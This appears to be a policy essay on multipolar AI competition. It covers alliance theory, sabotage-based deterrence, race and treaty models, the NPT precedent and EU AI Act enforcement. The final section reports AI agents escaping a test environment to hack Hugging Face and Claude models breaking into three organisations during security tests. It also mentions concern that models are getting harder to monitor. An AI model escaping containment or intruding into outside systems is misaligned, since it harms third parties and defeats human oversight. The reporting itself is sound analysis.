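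The American and Chinese economies are connected, unlike the American and Soviet economies during the Cold War. China's chipmakers use machines from America's allies, and American companies want Chinese customers. These ties give the two governments more to quarrel about, but also a reason to avoid a complete break.

Waltz's tolerance of overreaction may not carry over to AI either. An unnecessary missile costs money and sits unused. If a government deploys an AI system too early because it fears a rival, the system could be misaligned, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* this kind of haste leads to the death of almost everyone. If that risk is real, overreaction is not clearly the lesser evil, though Waltz's ranking is more plausible if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control.

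Christensen and Snyder's argument applies more directly, because it depends on what leaders believe. The officials in *AI 2027* who fear that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless believe, much as European leaders did in 1914, that the attacker has the advantage. Governments with such fears would have reason to make firm commitments to allies early, and with several powers this could produce chain-ganging even if the fears were mistaken. If governments instead expected AI to improve slowly, each might leave others to restrain a dangerous project. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the same theory to America's Asian allies and expects the rivalry with China to leave them less room to hedge.

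If Copeland's theory is right, export controls that make an American victory in the AI race more likely may also raise the risk of war. China is the weaker power in AI compute, and it may fall further behind if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Controls that widen this gap may convince Beijing that its decline is deep and inevitable, which is when Copeland expects a second-ranked power to consider war. Something similar happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where China considers fighting because it can't get a mutual slowdown.

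There are two good replies to this worry. China might not regard a gap in compute as a decline in its overall power, especially while its models remain close to America's and it leads in energy. And both countries have nuclear weapons, so a preventive war could destroy the state that started it. The danger would increase if Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon make their nuclear forces useless, because waiting would then mean losing their deterrent.

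Wayman's two dimensions help to show which changes in AI would matter. The table replaces his poles with states that lead in AI:

| | Two opposed camps | Looser camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Two leading AI states** | The choice Washington forces on Europe at the end of *Europe 2031* | The world in 2026, where many states deal with both leaders |
| **Three or more leading AI states** | A hypothetical European leader firmly allied with the United States | CFG's Plateau future, if the company that nearly catches up does so |

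The placement of 2026 is approximate because the United States and China are both trying to organise their partners. Wayman concludes from the twentieth century that two dominant powers with loose alignments are the safest combination. He recommends political diversity among alliances but opposes spreading weapons technology that would create more poles.

If this advice applied to AI, it would fully support neither side of the scenario debate. It would be a reason to be wary of a third frontier developer, but also to care about states that deal with both leaders, since in Wayman's theory these states keep the camps loose. They can host talks, as Paris did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy. Cross-cutting ties can also do harm. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which gained influence in the Arab world by arming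 militant states against Israel. A leading power could similarly use AI exports to inflame a regional dispute and split its rival's coalition.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it believed the project was about to give the rival decisive dominance or escape human control. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. Since each leading state can expect this reaction, none should try to win outright. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and holds that the leading powers are already in this position.

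The analogy is imperfect even with two states. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. It therefore works only if rivals can tell how far the project has got. The penalty is also much smaller. Waltz argues that a merely possible nuclear response is enough to deter, because a state that provokes one risks losing everything. A government whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only some months of work. It might take that risk unless it thought sabotage was very likely to succeed, and in *AI 2027* the American cyberattacks on DeepCent achieve very little.

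A third capable state complicates the arrangement further. It does not need a frontier model, because a country can be good at cyberattacks without being good at training AI. Russia is the obvious candidate, so more states may be able to enforce this kind of deterrence than it is meant to deter.

Sabotage becomes harder to attribute when more states are capable of it. If an important American project fails suspiciously and only China has the means and the motive, the United States has one foreign suspect. If Russia is also capable, it has two, and each may hope that the other gets the blame. A third state might even want the two leading powers to fight. The United States could wait for better evidence before it retaliates, but rivals that expect it to wait have less reason to refrain from sabotage.

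Each state also has its own idea of when a project becomes intolerable. Suppose China would act when an American system reached a capability level of 80 on some agreed scale, and Russia would act at 60. The American project is safe from both only below 60, the lower of the two thresholds. Adding another state can lower this limit or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A lower limit could restrain a reckless developer, but the most nervous government could also start a crisis over a project that the others would have accepted.

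Finally, a third state can weaken deterrence through buck-passing, even though it adds to the means of enforcing it. In a purely illustrative case, if China would respond to a dangerous American project with a probability of 60 per cent, and Russia would independently do the same, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. But sabotage is expensive and invites retaliation, so each may prefer to leave it to the other. If that halves both probabilities, the chance of any response falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, which is less than the 60 per cent with China alone.

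American nuclear strategists face a related problem as China expands its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and never covered China. Some strategists think the United States now needs enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. Others think building that many would set off an arms race without making anyone safer.

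The arithmetic of three-way parity helps explain the second view. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of warheads held by three states, and suppose each wants at least as many as the other two combined. The first two goals require *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so the third state must have no warheads. Three armed states therefore can't all meet this goal, whereas two can by holding equal numbers.

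Waltz calls nuclear weapons absolute rather than relative, meaning that a state needs enough surviving weapons to retaliate and gains nothing from having more. A third power raises the number of weapons each state needs, since a state might have to survive an attack by both of the others, but all three can still have enough.

AI fits this solution only in part. A lead in AI is relative, so three states that each insist on leading can't all succeed. The ability to disrupt someone else's project is closer to Waltz's idea of "enough", because China would not need as much compute as the United States to damage an American data centre. But governments would have much more trouble measuring a rival's progress in AI than counting missile silos from satellites. They would also have much more trouble identifying a covert saboteur than telling where a missile came from, which they can usually do. Both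 problems get worse with each additional state that has the means to interfere.

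## Whether fewer parties make an agreement on AI easier

Governments could negotiate a limit on AI projects instead of threatening to sabotage each other's. Two-power scenarios usually leave this negotiation to Washington and Beijing, as *AI 2040* does. One defence of this choice is that two governments can reach and enforce an agreement that twenty could not. But even an agreement that is easy to reach can fail if a country that never signed it has enough chips to exceed the limit.

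### Why small numbers help

Waltz made the case for small numbers in chapter 7 of *Theory of International Politics* by comparing states to firms. In a market with thousands of sellers, no single firm has much effect on prices. When a few firms dominate, they can watch one another and come to an understanding. Waltz argued that bargaining gets harder with each additional party, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parties, and so does the work of checking that everyone keeps the bargain. A larger group is also likely to be more diverse. Each party also has less reason to put effort into negotiating, since one of two parties can expect about half the benefits and one of ten only about a tenth.

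The comparison also shows a weakness of small groups. Firms usually collude at their customers' expense, and their arrangement lasts only as long as newcomers can't enter the market. The cost of compute keeps most newcomers out of frontier AI today, but a two-power agreement would have to last even if that cost fell.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that when states have no authority above them, having more parties makes it harder to find a common interest and act on it in time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two governments each had to work out what the other would accept, and did. In 1914, several governments were involved, and it was hard even to tell which of them mattered. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to keep its promises.

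Oye's most important point is that two states can each cooperate as long as the other does and answer any violation in kind, but in a larger group the same response also hurts members that have kept their word. Suppose the United States and nineteen other states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and one of the others trains one anyway. If the United States retaliates by training a larger model of its own, it also threatens the eighteen states that complied, and some of them may then abandon the limit too.

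Shared rules and joint enforcement can reduce this problem by singling out the violator. Oye's example is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which NATO members and Japan agreed on a list of goods to keep from the Soviet Union. The list made clear which exports counted as violations, so no government had to retaliate over other exports. Members of an AI agreement could similarly cut off only the violator's chip supplies. But governments already need to cooperate a good deal to set up such a body.

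The alternative is to leave some states out. Oye warns that a smaller group usually gains less from cooperating, and that outsiders harmed by the cooperation may try to undermine it. In the 1930s, for example, Britain responded to other countries' exclusive trade deals by securing preferential access to its own empire.

Some problems can't be solved by an agreement that leaves states out. A government in a trade war can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to the rest. But a single supplier that refuses to join an embargo can provide the target with the technology it needs. A limit on training dangerous models is much more like an embargo, since one country with enough chips could train the model that the others had given up. The United States and China could still do some useful things without other countries, such as telling each other where their largest data centres are.

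The political scientist Randall Stone and his co-authors find that a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition whose members contribute little. This trade-off is a problem for an AI agreement, because a limit on training would need both deep commitments and wide membership.

### When rivals compare their gains

A government may judge a deal by its *relative gains*, meaning what it gains compared with what others gain. It might then refuse a deal that would benefit it because its rival would benefit just as much. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this concern impedes cooperation between two states, but shows that it matters less with more than two competitors. Relative gains are therefore a bigger obstacle to agreement between two powers than among several.

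A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two of *n* states sign a deal worth *g* to each, and the rest gain nothing. Each signatory compares itself with *n* − 1 other states, only one of which has gained anything, so the others have gained *g*/(*n* − 1) on average. The signatory's relative gain is

*g* − *g*/(*n* − 1) = *g*(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose two states sign an agreement that gives each of them a gain of *g* and gives other states nothing. If there are no other states, neither signatory gains relative to its competitor. With three states in total, each signatory gains *g*/2 more than the average of its competitors, and with five it gains 3*g*/4 more. A government that cared only about its relative position would therefore have no reason to sign in a world of two states, but a good reason in a world of five.

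The calculation gives all competitors equal weight, but the United States and China do not. Suppose Washington gives China a weight of *w* and divides the remaining 1 − *w* among everyone else. Its relative gain is then *g*(1 − *w*), however many other states there are. If *w* is 0.9, this is a tenth of *g*. If China also gained 20 per cent more than the United States, the American relative gain would be *g* − 0.9 × 1.2*g*, or −0.08*g*, and Washington would refuse. Extra states therefore make a deal easier only if the two leading powers regard them as serious competitors. Snidal similarly concludes that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are central.

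Other scholars have challenged Snidal's assumptions. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objects that with these assumptions Snidal avoids the realist argument, and Snidal replies with a further proof that his result doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argues that states compare percentage gains and that new states usually appear when an old one breaks up. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can still block cooperation as the number of states grows.

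Mosher's point about percentages matters for AI because the United States has about 72 per cent of recently acquired compute and China about 10 per cent. A deal that gave each country one more percentage point would increase China's holding by a tenth and America's by only 1.4 per cent. American officials could reject that as a bad bargain even though the amounts were equal. The point about break-ups is less relevant, since a new AI power would more likely emerge by building data centres or by merging efforts within the EU.

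The simple calculation also leaves out harm to states outside the deal. If the agreement harms each of them by *h*, a signatory's relative gain rises to (*g* + *h*)(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). With three states and *h* equal to *g*, it doubles from *g*/2 to *g*. Governments that care only about their relative position would prefer deals that hurt everyone else. The United States and China might find it quite easy to sign an agreement that shared out the world's chips between them and rationed other countries' access, but the chips' suppliers would have a strong reason to resist.

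More competitors make it easier for two states to agree on how to profit from AI, but harder for them to agree on safety measures that benefit everyone. Suppose each signatory to a safety agreement gives up an amount *c* to make AI safer, and all *n* states in the world benefit equally, whether or not they signed. The shared benefit cancels out, so if two states sign, each has a relative gain (its own gain minus the average gain of the other states) of −*c*(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). This is zero with two states, −*c*/2 with three and −3*c*/4 with five.

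Governments also care about survival, regardless of how they compare with others. Snidal finds that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, meaning that a government would not benefit from cheating on a cooperative partner. If leaders believed that a race could kill everyone, they might see no benefit in cheating, and their concern about relative gains would then be a much smaller obstacle to an agreement.

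### What extra competitors do to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens without an agreement. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

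A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

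When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. If μ and *e* both equal 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Each team is less likely to win when there are five, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what they know. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with enmity of 0.5:

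| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the risk in only one of these cases, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. In the bottom row, more teams always increase the risk. AI developers today seem closer to that row, because they publish test results and try one another's models, though they also keep some models secret.

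The model counts teams, not countries, so a world with two AI powers may still have eight teams. It can show that restraint is more valuable when there are many competitors, but because it leaves out negotiations, it can't show how hard it would be for them to agree on restraint.

Newer models allow competitors to slow down or stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries a choice between a moratorium and a race, with a safety level of 1 for a country that stops and 0.85 for one that races. A country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so *W* is the advantage of winning. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster, and racing against a country that has stopped guarantees victory, then racing is worth 0.85. If two evenly matched countries both stop, each can expect 1 − *W*/2, which is better whenever *W* is below 0.3. So even a selfish government may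 prefer a moratorium if coming second is not much worse than winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research may fall behind. When the danger is moderate, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. An agreement could help simply by convincing each firm that the other will slow down. Faster safety research makes slowing down more likely but doesn't rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. The model has only two firms, and reassuring ten firms in this way would presumably be harder.

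*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing companies with the same companies under a common rule. When they compete, the companies go from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since several inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, but they show how much coordination could help if that example is roughly right.

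In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. One reason is that each company counts only its own share of the damage, which is a half with two companies and a fifth with five. If each new company adds its own danger, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in Gan's numerical examples.

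When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down less, so the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would from a rule that binds everyone. Having few parties doesn't guarantee such a rule. Only six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and it commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore expects that the accord won't slow the race.

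These models mostly treat competitors as equals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines why rivals might deploy AI too early despite a shared danger, assumes at first that everyone learns about safety at the same rate. It notes that the risks would differ if some rivals invested more in safety than others. A new entrant could then be more or less dangerous than the existing leaders.

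Experiments add a psychological reason to worry about extra competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that human players who fall behind are more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game, in which unsafe development is faster, from two companies to more, with language models as the players. A race with a single leader has one company behind if there are two companies, and four behind if there are five. However, a safety failure in this game wipes out only the earnings of the company responsible. Players might be more careful, or more eager to restrain one another, if one company's failure could ruin them all.

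### A limit that needs other states' consent

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Under the paper's plan, states would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that makes it possible to train dangerous models with less compute, and inspect one another to check compliance.

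The United States and China could not carry out the whole of an agreement on AI alone, because other countries make the chips or host data centres. Suppose the agreement needs five of these countries, and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the agreement would fail about two times in five even if the United States and China both kept their word.

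Independence is probably the wrong assumption, because the same events would influence all five governments. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington and Beijing jointly back the agreement, and that each country complies with probability 0.98 if they do and 0.58 if they don't. Each country's overall probability of complying is still 0.9, but the chance that all five comply rises to about 0.74. If the five always made the same choice, that chance would be 0.9.

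One country's compliance could also make another more likely to defect. Once four suppliers have stopped selling to a banned project, the fifth can charge much more for its goods. The last country to join can also demand the largest concession. In the worst case, no two countries defect at the same time, so the five 10 per cent chances of defection add up to 50 per cent. The chance that all five comply must therefore lie between 50 and 90 per cent, depending largely on how well the two leading powers can get the others to comply.

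The requirement that all five comply matters more than whether they decide independently. If any four were enough, the probability of success would be 92 per cent even with independent decisions. Whether four are enough depends on what each country contributes. A country that hosts a large stock of chips has to comply, because its chips could be used to train a dangerous model whatever the others do. But a supplier that controls a chokepoint can halt production by itself for a time. If the aim is only to cut off new chips, one willing supplier may be enough, and the chance that at least one of five complies is 99.999 per cent.

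This fits Barnett's judgement that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. It suggests that negotiators should worry more about countries with large data centres than about every country in the supply chain. A treaty that also allows some chips to be made and sold would need more from suppliers, because each would have to keep accurate records and allow inspections.

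Barnett doesn't assume that every state must join at once. Diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few that refuse. But the number of states that matter could grow, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 after three years at the slower rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the faster one. A country that negotiators could safely ignore in the first year might undermine the agreement a few years later, unless the restrictions on research worked.

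A long negotiation could create hold-outs too. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Talks among more governments are likely to take longer, which would give each one more time to build a hidden reserve. This is a good argument for starting with a small group, though the United States and China could also stockpile during talks between just the two of them.

Barnett thinks a restraint regime could plausibly start with the United States and China, "with each bringing in their respective allies". Two changes could undermine this assumption about today's world. AI development could spread to more countries, which would give negotiators more governments to satisfy. Or the world could become "more multipolar", by which Barnett means that states are less clearly aligned with either power. In Wayman's terms, the second change concerns bloc polarity more than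 the number of poles.

The assumption may already be partly false, since the Netherlands has resisted some American demands and South Korea still depends on Chinese customers. It isn't obvious which power would bring India or the Gulf states into an agreement, and both powers might have to offer them something. Washington and Beijing could reduce the problem by making the same demand together, because a country that normally plays one against the other could not do so.

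Wayman's results on twentieth-century wars favour two powers with loose alignments, but Barnett's route to a treaty is easier if alignments are tight. Countries that deal with both leading powers may make a war less likely and a global limit on AI harder to enforce, so a scenario writer can't treat them as simply good or bad for safety.

Barnett also doubts that governments would accept intrusive inspections today. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging for an agreement between two powers, but less useful for predicting whether India would open a military data centre to Chinese inspectors, or whether the Gulf states would admit inspectors from both leading powers.

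### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful test because two powers agreed on much of it before opening it to everyone. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not settled it. Other governments then obtained changes, including firmer promises about access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament talks. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

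The United States and the Soviet Union brought most countries into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but slowly. West Germany and Japan, two American allies that could have built nuclear weapons, ratified it only in 1975 and 1976. France and China, which already had such weapons, joined in 1992. About 190 states eventually became members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

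The history supports the two-power position on how to start, because two governments wrote a draft that a larger group might never have produced, and the smaller states improved the bargain without taking control of it. It also supports the many-power position, because the superpowers needed the smaller states' consent and had to offer them something in return.

But the NPT required much less of the two leading powers than an AI limit would. The United States and the Soviet Union, its main drafters, kept their nuclear weapons, while most other members agreed not to acquire any. The superpowers limited their own arsenals through separate agreements with each other. An AI limit would have to restrain the American and Chinese projects first, and other countries would also have to give up some of the technology's economic benefits. The closest parallel to the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology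 would be guaranteed access to safe AI models. Barnett's plan could accommodate this, since countries could keep using existing models that are not dangerous.

Security guarantees also helped make the NPT acceptable. West Germany and Japan could forgo their own nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. An American promise to share AI would be a weaker substitute, because Washington could withdraw access at any time, as European governments discover in *Europe 2031*.

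Verification is also harder for AI models than for nuclear material. Inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, and a state that gives some away no longer has it, whereas anyone with access to an AI model can copy it. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at around one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive, and notes that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT would therefore have to control chips and training before a dangerous model existed, since inspectors would have much less chance of containing it afterwards.

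The biggest difference between the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and an AI treaty is how many failures each could survive. The NPT remained useful after four states outside it had built nuclear weapons, because those weapons did not automatically cause a catastrophe. If a single uncontrolled AI system could threaten everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed four times. If the danger grows more gradually, or if other countries can defend themselves against a rogue system, a treaty could tolerate some hold-outs. An agreement that began with two powers and took years to expand would then be much more useful.

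## Whether European Union regulation changes what AI developers do

The European Union can set limits on AI before Washington and Beijing agree on any. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If American developers build their models differently to keep selling in Europe, a scenario writer has good reason to model the EU's decisions, even though the EU hosts no frontier developer. The reason is much weaker if they only prepare extra documents for European customers.

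### How a market exports its rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide. A company that wants European customers has to obey European rules when it serves them, and it may then find it cheaper to obey the same rules everywhere. Other governments sometimes copy the rules afterwards. Bradford lists five conditions:

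- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too.
- The target of the rules can't easily leave. Consumers mostly stay where they are, whereas capital can move abroad.
- Making separate versions for different markets is impossible, or costs more than it saves.

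The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to comply with it, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system for people outside the EU.

Europe seems to meet the first condition for AI because it matters much more as a customer than as a producer. It has little of the world's AI compute, but Frederike puts its share of world GDP at close to 25 per cent.

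### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Act's strictest rules apply mainly to the largest models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries *systemic risk*, or a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks.

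These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so developers don't face 27 national regulators with different approaches.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly severe powers. The Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model, and the developer must give it access, including to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market.

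The Commission can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to let it evaluate a model.

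Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more questions, though signing does not prove that a company has obeyed the law.

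The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, relaxed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to the whole industry, which makes it easier for Meta to stay outside the code. But it did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

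A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem for the European Commission's AI Office than a lack of legal power. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent scientists helps, but the Office will probably depend heavily on what developers tell it. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough.

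### Whether a developer could leave

Companies have often kept products out of Europe for a while. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish data-protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed EU competition law. None of these companies left the European market, and the disputes were mainly about data protection and competition, not the safety rules in the AI Act.

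Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, is closer to the cases that matter in AI scenarios. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access to a new model but talks with Anthropic had not got that far, KFGO reported. The Commission said that once its powers took effect, it would secure access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access before August. The approaching deadline may have helped, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to let defenders prepare.

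Daan Juijn, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, thinks European leverage will shrink as compute becomes scarce. In *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (Science|Business, 2026), he argues that the AI Act rests on the assumption that American companies will not want to lose the European market. If these companies can sell all their compute elsewhere, he says, they have "very little incentive" to keep serving Europeans.

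This objection is serious because a developer that can sell its compute elsewhere may lose little by leaving Europe. Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year in Europe and spends €0.2 billion complying with EU rules. Ignoring running costs, leaving would cost it €9.8 billion if the compute then stood idle, but only €0.3 billion if it could sell the same compute to other customers for €9.5 billion. A modest increase in compliance costs could then drive it out.

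The second figure depends on other customers paying almost as much as Europeans. Moving the compute that serves a whole continent to other markets would probably lower prices there. If the other customers paid €8 billion, leaving would cost €1.8 billion. European companies can also bid for scarce compute, and a developer that left would lose long-term customers to its competitors.

Revenue by region also helps to explain why some companies are likely to stay. Alphabet made about 29 per cent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, nearly ten times the maximum fine of 3 per cent, so Google has a lot to lose from a complete break with the EU. But this region is larger than the EU, and most of the revenue comes from advertising, so the figure does not show that Google would keep offering its newest models to Europeans. Juijn's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI and Anthropic,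 which depend much more directly on selling access to their models.

EU regulation has much more influence on a company's commercial decisions than on a decision by the American government to keep its best AI at home. In *Europe 2031*, the US government rations access by country, and Frederike observes that the scenario treats this as a routine response to scarcity. A company under such an order couldn't choose to supply Europe even if Europeans offered the highest price.

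### Whether one model can follow two sets of rules

Bradford's last condition is the hardest to judge. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI rules are easier to divide by market than data-protection rules were. Once the expensive work of building a model is done, a developer can sell that same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers.

Iradukunda argued in 2025 that this does not apply to the code of practice, because its safety measures concern the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so signatories would treat the code as their worldwide standard. Both arguments can be right, because the Act and the code contain several kinds of duty:

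| Duty | Could a developer do it for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Documents for European customers | Yes, at little cost |
| Filters on what a model will answer | Usually, by checking where the user is |
| Incident reports to the AI Office | Yes, and other governments may never see them |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since the same model is on sale elsewhere |
| Protection against theft of the model | No, since a thief could copy it from any data centre |

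The measures in the last two rows could benefit people far outside Europe. But they change a developer's behaviour only if the EU demands more than the developer would have done anyway. Most leading American developers already test for dangerous abilities and try to protect their models. Their willingness to sign the code might mean that the EU influenced them, or that the code required little they weren't already doing. If the AI Office rejected a weak safety test and made the developer repeat it, that would be much better evidence of EU influence than a signature.

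### The first test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

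Two incidents had given the Office an obvious place to start. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. This early warning to officials is a modest example of European influence, since it did not prevent either incident.

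The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

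In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. A government would need to answer these questions before it could judge whether a developer still controlled its systems.

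Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

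The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think it puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits planned trials better than an agent that escapes from a laboratory test.

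The Commission probably has a stronger case if the models involved were already on sale in Europe than if they were unreleased, because developers must assess the risks of models on sale there. If the companies won, the regulation would have a large gap, since an AI system can do harm outside the laboratory before anyone has sold it.

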